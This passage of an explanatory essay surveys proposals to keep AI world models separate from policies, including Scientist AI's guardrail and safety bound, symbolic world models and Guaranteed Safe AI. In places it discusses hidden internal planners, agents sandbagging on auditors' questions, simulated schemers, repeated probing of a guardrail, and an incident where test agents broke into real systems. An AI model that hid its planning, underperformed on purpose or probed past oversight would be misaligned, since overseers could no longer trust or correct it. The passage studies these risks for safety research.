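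The researchers also call the network a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that pursues goals of its own through internal search. Its training reward subtracted a small amount for each step, but the values in its path channels don't measure a path's length. The agent usually takes the shorter path only because that path connects to the target first, and the researchers could make it take the longer one. This mismatch is harmless in Sokoban, but it shows that a hidden planner can judge plans by a standard that an auditor wouldn't find by reading the reward function.

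### Look-ahead in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, combines a tree search with a policy network that suggests moves. Its explicit world model is the rules of chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network without the search. They selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version didn't. The best line in each puzzle was at least three moves long, counting the opponent's reply.

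Their main method was *activation patching*. They changed one detail of a position so that the best move was different, ran the network on both versions, and copied the internal numbers for a single square from the altered run into the original one. If the network's answer changed, those numbers had mattered. Patching the square where the third move would land, in one middle layer, had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 percent. No other square had nearly as large an effect, except the altered square and the square where the first move lands.

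"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" also identifies a component that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. The network has about 1.5 million numbers of the kind this component uses to move information. Setting just one of them to zero had an effect at least as large as cutting the probability of the correct move from 50 to 18 percent in more than a tenth of the puzzles. A probe on the trained network predicted the third move's landing square correctly 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a probe on an untrained network.

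Jenner and colleagues chose these unusually complex positions because look-ahead was likely to help, and they didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, has since found evidence that the network considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that the network's learned preferences can override its look-ahead.

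Giving a system a separate world model does not guarantee that its policy won't learn to look ahead. Leela has an explicit planner with a perfect world model, and its policy learned to look ahead anyway. It learned this by training on the results of an earlier version's searches, much as MuZero's prior does. An overseer who read only the search tree would see which moves the network favoured but not the look-ahead behind them.

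### Extraction without separation

Dividing an agent into modules can't guarantee that its policy lacks a world model of its own. But if capable policies contain world models, overseers might be able to extract them and get some of the benefits of separation from agents built without it. Richens and colleagues propose this as an answer to the worry that model-free agents will become capable in environments that people can't model. Oversight matters most when agents are good at long tasks, and the extracted model should become more accurate as the agent gets better at them.

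Extraction could also expose a world model hidden in the policy of a separated agent. Suppose the official world model gives a mug a 70 percent chance of staying upright, but the policy chooses actions as if the chance were 90 percent. Either the policy contains information that the official model lacks, or it plans badly. Either way, the preview is an unreliable prediction of what the robot will do.

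Extraction faces serious practical obstacles. The auditor must be able to give the agent new goals, which is impossible for a policy trained on one fixed task. Richens and colleagues present extraction as a complement to planning and inverse reinforcement learning. Planning uses a model and a goal to find a policy, inverse reinforcement learning uses a policy and a model to find the goal, and extraction uses a policy and a goal to find the model. An auditor who knows neither the goal nor the model can't expect to recover both. The agent's choices would also reveal much less if it deliberately did badly on the auditor's questions.

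The number of questions is another problem. The 20-state environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome, but a kitchen with 20 objects that can each be in any of ten places has 10²⁰ states, so an auditor could check only a few important transitions, such as what happens when the arm hits the vase.

Reading the network's internal state reduces the number of questions needed, but hidden plans are harder to use than explicit ones. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) compared how well an observer could predict different agents' next five actions from their internal states. Access to the plans of agents with explicit planners, including MuZero, made predictions much more accurate. The benefit was less clear for DRC, whose plans are hidden. The study also points out that designers can train an explicit world model to track any feature they consider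 useful, including features that don't affect the reward, such as a vase. Extraction can't recover such features if the policy never learned them.

### Restricting the policy

Designers could instead try to keep the policy from forming its own world model by limiting its size, its inputs or how far ahead it has to look.

A very small policy, like the controller of Ha and Schmidhuber's racing car, can't store much. But in Sokoban, shrinking the network made it generalize worse. Guez and colleagues compared the full DRC with a version that had one layer and no repeated computation. When both trained on 10,000 levels, the gap between training and test performance was 6.5 percentage points for the large network and 33.5 for the small one. On levels with seven boxes instead of the usual four, the large network's performance fell by 3.5 percent and the small one's by 18.5 percent.

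These results are consistent with small policies planning less well, but Guez and colleagues didn't look for plans inside the networks. Limiting a policy's computation or memory may not prevent planning either. Bush and colleagues report evidence of planning in a DRC agent that lacked the repeated computation and in a ResNet, which carries no memory from one step to the next. A designer who accepts a weak policy may not be able to rely on an explicit planner to compensate, because the planners in MuZero-style agents failed at many tasks without a good policy prior.

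Limiting a policy's inputs can backfire by leading it to learn a world model. In *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) often hid the environment from an agent during training. The agent learned a world model to fill the gaps, although nobody had trained it to predict anything. Permanently withholding information is more promising, since a policy that never receives any sign of the vase can't learn how the vase behaves. But that policy can't avoid the vase either, so the planner would have to ensure that it's avoided.

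Limiting the horizon has the best theoretical support, because Richens and colleagues proved that a perfect myopic agent needs no world model. But an agent may still learn a world model it doesn't need, and a policy that makes one decision at a time isn't necessarily myopic in their sense. Leela's network receives one position and outputs one set of move probabilities, yet it learned to look several moves ahead because the moves it copied came from a search. A designer who wants a short-sighted policy would therefore have to give up MuZero's method of training the policy on a planner's choices.

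## Predictors built without a policy

The surest way to keep a policy from learning a private world model is not to train a policy. Developers would train only a predictor, which answers questions about what is true and what would happen. If they wanted the system to act, they would add that ability later, either in code that people can read or as a separate agent whose actions the predictor checks. This is the strongest form of separation researchers have proposed, and so far it is mostly theoretical.

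### Scientist AI

The most developed proposal comes from a group led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) calls for an AI that explains observations instead of acting on the world. This *Scientist AI* combines a world model, which generates theories to explain the data, with an *inference machine*, which uses those theories to answer questions.

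The inference machine has to average over all the plausible theories, because using only the most likely one can miss a risk. Suppose the kitchen robot is about to swing its arm past a vase. Given the data, there is a 60 percent chance that the vase is glued to its shelf, in which case the swing is harmless, and a 40 percent chance that it is loose, in which case the swing would break it half the time. A system that used only the likelier theory would estimate no risk. Averaging over both gives 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5, or a 20 percent chance that the vase breaks.

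Bengio and colleagues want scientists to use such a system to speed up research, and developers to use it as a guardrail that blocks an agent's dangerous actions. They also hope it could help people build superintelligent AI more safely. They expect it to become safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and more computation should bring the system closer to that solution.

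### Facts and claims

The 2025 paper makes its case without equations. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, supply them. Their *Predictor* takes a statement y and some context x, and returns a probability Q(y | x). Its training target is the Bayesian posterior:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Here Dₙ is a fixed dataset of n observations, and P₀ is a prior over causal explanations that favours simple ones. An honest Predictor, in their sense, reports its best approximation of this number regardless of the answer's effects, though that answer can still be wrong.

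An ordinary language model learns to continue human text, including lies, threats and pleas. To avoid this, Bengio and colleagues would first *contextualise* the data. Measurements, program outputs and proven theorems enter the dataset as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a factual record that somebody communicated it. For example, the claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward becomes a record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated this in 2025, and "Hello!" becomes a record that a certain person said it.

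The Predictor must then estimate whether the claims are true. A second learned component, the *Explainer*, proposes statements that might explain a record, and the Predictor assigns probabilities to them. If the record contains a claim, one of the Explainer's proposals must be that the claim is true.

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of a company that states that its product is safe. Suppose the Predictor starts with a 50 percent probability that the product is safe. A company with a safe product would make this statement 95 percent of the time, and a company with an unsafe one 60 percent of the time. The statement raises the probability to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.3), or 61 percent. Next, a customer writes that the product caught fire. Such a report would appear 5 percent of the time with a safe product and 40 percent of the time with an unsafe one, so the probability that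 the product is safe drops to 17 percent. Whether the product is safe is unobserved, but it helps explain both statements, and the Predictor does not need to imitate either speaker.

The approach depends heavily on how well contextualisation works, and Bengio and colleagues specify its requirements without giving an algorithm. They also assume that the Predictor will learn what "X is true" means in areas where almost all of its data consists of claims. If it came to treat the phrase as "people generally say X", it would again be imitating what people say. They suggest checking for this by comparing the answers it gives to factual and reported versions of the same claim, and to paraphrases, translations and contradictions of it.

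### Training without regard to consequences

A predictor that learned nothing from human motives could still develop goals if its answers affected the world. *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded, compares such a predictor to a footballer who plays for Brazil and has to predict the result of his own match. He can make sure he is right by predicting a defeat and then playing badly.

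Bengio and colleagues respond with a requirement called *consequence-invariance*: no part of training may reward, penalise or select a Predictor because of what its answers cause. This excludes reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. Developers also may not choose between two saved versions by checking which made better forecasts after release, since the better one may have influenced events. A company may not keep whichever version its customers liked best, either. Developers can use observations made after release only as ordinary records in a later dataset for a new training run.

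One suggested way to build this in uses a stop-gradient. The loss J has two terms:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; Dₙ) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past))

The first term fits beliefs about the past to the data. The second makes forecasts agree with those beliefs, and the barrier, sg, prevents errors in the forecasts from changing the beliefs. If the data show that the vase is loose, training can't remove that belief to reduce the error in a forecast. Bengio and colleagues have not yet analysed whether this construction meets their formal definition of consequence-invariance.

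That definition relies on symmetry. The possible futures can be relabelled in a way that leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged, for instance by swapping heads and tails in every future coin toss. Training must treat any Predictor and its relabelled version alike. In the paper's example, a marker moves one step left or right at a time, and the published forecast influences which way it goes. A Predictor could steer the marker to position 5 by forecasting "right" whenever it is below 5 and "left" whenever it is above. The mirror image of that Predictor would steer to −5 with equal accuracy, so training can't favour one over the other, and a symmetric Predictor could steer to neither. But a symmetric Predictor could still steer the marker to 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends on which symmetries a situation has.

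### The scaffold and the guardrail

Any agency in the system belongs in the *scaffold*, which is readable code that decides what to ask the Predictor and what to do with its answers. Before the scaffold releases an answer q, it asks the Predictor how likely some harmful event H would be if it released q, and how likely H would be if it released nothing. It then compares the two on a log-odds scale, where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)):

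rise in risk = logit Q(H | release q) − logit Q(H | withhold q)

If the rise reaches a threshold α, the scaffold withholds the answer. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that they would, but also a 30 percent chance that releasing this number will lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction.

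Measuring risk in log-odds makes the guardrail stricter about rare events than about likely ones. With α at 0.5, it would block an answer that raised the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, a log-odds increase of 0.69. It would allow one that raised the risk from 50 to 60 percent, a log-odds increase of 0.41, although that adds a hundred times as much probability of harm.

The rule also assumes that doing nothing is safe. That is reasonable for a system that answers questions, but a kitchen robot that stops while carrying a pan of hot oil may cause an accident. Bengio and colleagues say that agents would need a separate safe fallback.

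### The safety bound

The main theorem concerns whether training might produce a dangerous Predictor by accident. A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its own guardrail would raise the risk of H by more than a limit set by the designers. The posterior Pₙ is the judge of that risk. At every stage of training,

P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band when all randomly initialised Predictors are sorted into narrow bands by their loss. C is the most that training can multiply the share of dangerous Predictors within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million.

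The proof is short, because the share in every band is at most C × R and so the average over bands is too. It is harder to show that R and C are small.

Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm takes many coordinated errors. In their example, a Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and it might have to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users to let the chatbot harm them through gradual influence. If 1 percent of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share that made all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this figure as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence.

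But the number is so small because the estimate treats the errors as independent. A neural network uses some of the same mechanisms to judge many of the 10,000 messages, so if one flaw made it underrate gradual manipulation, that flaw could cause all the errors at once. If 1 percent of networks had the flaw, the share would be 1 percent. The paper's appendix includes a similar caveat, that the estimate weakens if the harmful errors lie along directions in which networks with similar losses commonly differ.

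They argue that C should be small because consequence-invariant training contains no signal that favors harm. Dangerous Predictors would be concentrated only if they happened to correlate with something that does affect training, such as the size of the gradients. This is plausible, but nobody can calculate C or R for a real network. Random networks almost never predict as well as trained ones, so the low-loss bands that matter most are hard to sample. Searching those bands could refute the claim that R is small, if researchers found many dangerous Predictors, but it couldn't prove the claim.

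The paper also has a simpler result that doesn't depend on these arguments. If the Predictor converges to Pₙ with enough computation, and Pₙ would be safe behind the guardrail, then the trained system will eventually be safe. This result doesn't cover the period before convergence, and any real system will stop training before it converges.

### What the authors leave open

The theorem uses Pₙ to assess risk, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal. If nothing in the dataset suggests that the vase is fragile, even a perfect Predictor will approve the swing that breaks it. Bengio and colleagues also exclude honest, uncoordinated mistakes, deliberate misuse, adversarial questions, interactions between several Predictors, and the safety of agents built on top of one.

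Even an ideal Predictor might be unsafe over many answers. Suppose α is 0.1, and each of 50 answers raises the log-odds of H by 0.09. The guardrail would release all of them. If the increases add up, a risk that began at 1 in 1,000 would end at about 8 percent. The paper that presents the theorem therefore lists the safety of the whole sequence as an extra condition that developers must check or assume, and suggests giving the system a total risk budget.

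People also have to define H. Bengio and colleagues concede that a definition that withstood optimisation pressure would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. They think an imperfect definition is enough here, because H is used only in the guardrail and the analysis, never as a training goal. LawZero says training should produce neither a sycophant nor a schemer, but it won't produce a saint. The Predictor can estimate whether an action breaks a moral principle without having a preference about whether anyone breaks it.

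Another gap is that some of the network's internal representations may have no verbal form. The Explainer's statements let people check only the reasoning that the system can put into words, and its designers acknowledge that the design only partly solves this problem.

### From paper to system

There seem to be no published results from a trained Predictor yet, and in November 2026 Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under construction. According to the same article, Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero (2026) announced in July that Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components at scale. The Predictor will be expensive to build because Bengio and colleagues don't want to start from a pretrained language model, but they suggest that fine-tuning one on contextualised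 data could provide early evidence.

Lu and Bengio describe the Predictor as one layer of protection alongside access controls, independent checks and monitoring. Before an agent installed a software patch, for example, the Predictor could estimate how likely the patch was to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or introduce a new weakness.

One of the incidents they review shows why the other layers matter. Anthropic's agents broke into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The agents' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines online. A guardrail that accepted those instructions as fact would have predicted no harm. Contextualisation might have helped, because the Predictor would have received only a record that someone had described the test as a simulation, but it would still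 have needed evidence that the description was false.

### A world model people can read

Scientist AI is a neural network that people ask questions. Thane Ruthenis, who argued in 2023 that understanding an AI's world model could be enough to align it, now wants to produce a world model as a symbolic structure with no agent attached. *Research Agenda*, from September 2025, compares reading this structure to learning a vast codebase and a new physics textbook at the same time. People would use the world model to find ways to make AI safe or to enhance human intelligence, without first having to align a superintelligent agent.

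The plan relies on compression. If the world consists of parts that form larger parts, as cells form organs and organs form bodies, then the shortest complete description of it should describe each regularity once and refer back to it. A powerful enough compression process would therefore discover those regularities. Ruthenis would measure length in a language people already know, such as Python. The process could still invent new concepts, but the shortest way to define them would be to build on familiar ones in small steps that people could follow. A neural network would be a poor way to shorten the description, because the description would have to list every weight.

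Ruthenis divides the work into three problems. The first is learning an abstraction from many examples of its parts. The theory for this is well developed, and John Wentworth is also working on it. The second is recognising a known abstraction in a new place, as when a news site's front page refers to different events each day. Ruthenis reports understanding this problem but not having formalised it. The third is sorting raw data into sets of comparable examples, for which there were only preliminary ideas.

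One commenter cited a theorem by Shane Legg that powerful predictors must be complex. Ruthenis replied that Wikipedia is also far too complex to hold in one's head, but people can find what they need in it. That seems a fair answer, because the theorem limits how short a good predictor can be, not how well organised. A researcher in program induction, the field that tries to infer programs from data, couldn't see what Ruthenis was adding to the neural networks and hierarchical representations the field has used for years, and Ruthenis answered in private.

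### A policy that has seen only the model

David Dalrymple (davidad) would add a policy after the world model is built. In his plan, specialised AI modules first help people build a world model that they understand. The developers then discard the modules and train a new policy entirely on simulations from that model.

Training the new policy in a simulation that people have already read and approved directly addresses the problem of hidden world models. The policy might well learn a private model, but only of that simulated world. It couldn't learn how to deceive its overseers from data about them unless they had included themselves in the simulation. The drawback is that the policy inherits every mistake in the simulation and has an incentive to exploit those mistakes, as Ha and Schmidhuber's controller did in its learned simulation of the video game Doom.

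Dalrymple and others generalised the idea in 2024 under the name *Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts: a world model, a specification of acceptable outcomes, and a verifier that proves that the AI meets the specification, or bounds the probability that it won't. The proof holds only within the world model. In the ten-state ring, nobody could state, let alone prove, that the robot spares the vase.

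Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded this approach through its Safeguarded AI programme. The original plan was to show that AI could work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees, and thereby build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper". In November 2025, ARIA dropped the part of the programme that would have trained specialised AI for this work. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved faster than expected and would soon have many of the abilities he needed anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have been chosen.

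Dalrymple has since become an adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann now directs it. In *Safeguarded AI*, a new thesis from May 2026, she reports that the £18 million meant for machine learning has gone into tools for modelling and proof. She also considers timely international agreement on a gatekeeper less likely than before, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

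The programme still funds much of what a gatekeeper would need. Its researchers want a common mathematical language for systems that combine software, physics, chance and neural networks. Specifications in that language could limit the probability of harm relative to doing nothing, the baseline that Scientist AI's guardrail also uses. Ammann proposes that AI search for *certificates*, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. A small, trusted program would check them. People would focus on the specifications and assumptions, and monitors would compare the model with what happens in operation.

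| Proposal | Form of the predictor | What acts |
|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | A neural network that assigns probabilities to statements | Readable code, or an outside agent behind the guardrail |
| Ruthenis's agenda | A symbolic structure that people can navigate | People, using what they learn from it |
| Dalrymple's plan | A mathematical model that people understand | A new policy trained only in simulation |

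### Simulated agents

People and organisations shape much of what happens in the world, so an accurate predictor has to model them, including the dishonest ones. A commenter on *Research Agenda* considers this a fundamental problem for any world model meant to contain no agent. A sufficiently detailed model of a schemer might scheme, especially if the simulated schemer suspected it was in a simulation and tried to influence whoever read the results.

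Ruthenis takes the danger seriously and suggests leaving agents out of the data, since a model of biology might be enough to design a medical treatment. The commenter replied that agents have affected nearly all the observations people have, so removing their traces could make the model very unreliable. Ruthenis also expects a good world model to reason about agents in the abstract, without simulating them in detail, much as a mathematician can find the sum of an infinite series without adding up the terms.

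The Predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose has to model people, because a guardrail must predict how they will react. They argue that it can represent a malicious agent without being one, since neither the data nor the training gives it anything to gain from its answers. If the evidence pointed to a hidden, scheming agent, an honest Predictor would raise its estimate of harm, and the guardrail would become more cautious.

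Limiting the output to a single probability also helps, because it gives a simulated schemer little room to persuade anyone. But this protection is easy to lose. The same paper shows that asking the Predictor for the probability of each possible next word recovers ordinary text prediction. A scaffold that did this could write whatever a given fraudster would write.

### Predictions that change what they predict

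Suppose a forecast can cause a shortage of dishwasher tablets. If the forecast probability of a shortage is below 50 percent, shoppers stay calm and the real chance is 10 percent. If the forecast is 50 percent or more, they panic and the real chance is 90 percent. Forecasts of 10 and 90 percent would both be accurate, so accuracy alone can't determine which one to publish, even though the choice changes how likely a shortage is.

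In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking what would happen in a hypothetical world where the AI didn't exist or had no influence. This removes the circularity, but the answer may be wrong about the real world once people have read it. The 2026 design treats publication as an intervention, and looks for a forecast q that remains correct after its release:

q = Q(y | x, do(release q))

In the example, this equation has two solutions, and the scaffold chooses between them by a written rule. If the rule prefers the solution with less predicted harm, the scaffold publishes 10 percent. The equation can also have no solution. If high forecasts led shops to restock and low ones led them to run down their supplies, every forecast might make itself wrong. The scaffold would then publish the forecast that came closest to being consistent.

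This answers the objection reasonably well, because it moves the choice out of the network and into a rule that people can inspect. The choice still isn't neutral, since someone who writes the rule for a forecaster that millions of people trust will have real influence over events.

### One loop away from an agent

Anyone with a good predictor can turn it into an agent with a short program. For each available action a, the program asks how likely the goal would be, and then it takes the best:

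a* = argmaxₐ Q(goal | context, do(a))

Using a Predictor to search for high-scoring actions, and repeating the search after every observation, gives the model-predictive control that LeCun recommends. Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees don't prevent anyone from using the Predictor in an agent this way. They reply that people could at least read the agent's goal, because it would be written down. But a readable goal can still be a bad one, and the search will also find actions that score well only because the Predictor is wrong about them.

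Using the Predictor as a guardrail for an outside agent has a similar weakness. If it wrongly approved 1 percent of harmful actions and its errors were independent, an agent that proposed 100 different harmful actions would have a 63 percent chance of getting at least one approved. The safety bound doesn't cover this case, since it excludes adversarial questions.

A commenter on *Research Agenda* pointed out that developers had quickly used reinforcement learning to turn language models into agents, and expected the same to happen to any new predictor. Ruthenis plans to share the dangerous parts only with people who understand the risk. The commenter answered that the founders of today's AI companies would probably have promised something similar. None of the three proposals has a technical way to prevent someone from turning its predictor into an agent. Whether that happens depends on who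 has the predictor and what the law allows them to do with it.

### Keeping up with trained agents

Developers may have little interest in a predictor if agents trained on outcomes are more capable. Bengio and colleagues argue that a Predictor could match a language model trained to predict the next word, because it could answer questions about which word comes next. But the strongest agents also learn from the results of their actions, which consequence-invariance rules out.

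The authors reply that the scaffold can search databases, run simulations and carry out experiments. They even allow a learned component to choose which tools to use, as long as its training rewards better predictions rather than effects on the world. This suits scientific research better than running a kitchen. A scaffold that acts has to come up with promising actions, and when Hamrick and colleagues removed MuZero's policy prior, its planner played badly even with a perfect simulator. A component that learned from experience which actions tend to succeed would supply promising actions, but that component would be a policy.

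Another commenter on *Research Agenda* thinks that even learning a good world model takes agency. One could discover endless facts about the wrinkles in a shirt, so something has to prefer some knowledge to the rest. Ruthenis answers that people can decide what the model learns by choosing the data, and can combine the model's concepts themselves when they need an invention. Choosing the data would work for a narrow question, such as how a disease spreads. The answer is less convincing for a model of everything, because people wouldn't know in advance which data mattered.

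ARIA's decision to cancel its plan to fund specialised systems is some evidence for the objection. The agency cancelled the plan before choosing any teams because it expected general-purpose AI, much of it trained on outcomes, to gain many of the same abilities soon. A separate predictor could still be a useful check on such systems even if it were less capable, provided it could recognise the harm in what they proposed.

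### Goals in the builder

A predictor without a policy could still be built by a process that has goals. Ruthenis raises this worry about the standalone world model, because compressing the whole world into a short description would take an extremely powerful search, and that search might itself become an agent. *Research Agenda* leaves the design of the search open, so nobody can yet judge how likely this is.

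The Scientist AI proposal relies on its safety bound to address the possibility of a hidden agent. The bound counts only harmful behaviour, so it applies equally to a Predictor with an agent hidden in its weights and one that is merely inaccurate. It also requires R and C to be small. Networks trained on reward, such as the Sokoban agents, have learned to plan internally, but there is no comparable experiment on a network trained to approximate a posterior over contextualised statements.

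Dalrymple's plan discards the modules that helped build the model but keeps the parts they wrote. If a module left the vase out of the modelled kitchen, by accident or otherwise, the new policy would train without it. ARIA's trusted checker could still confirm every proof about that kitchen, whoever wrote the proof. Only a person who compared the model with the real kitchen would notice that the vase was missing.
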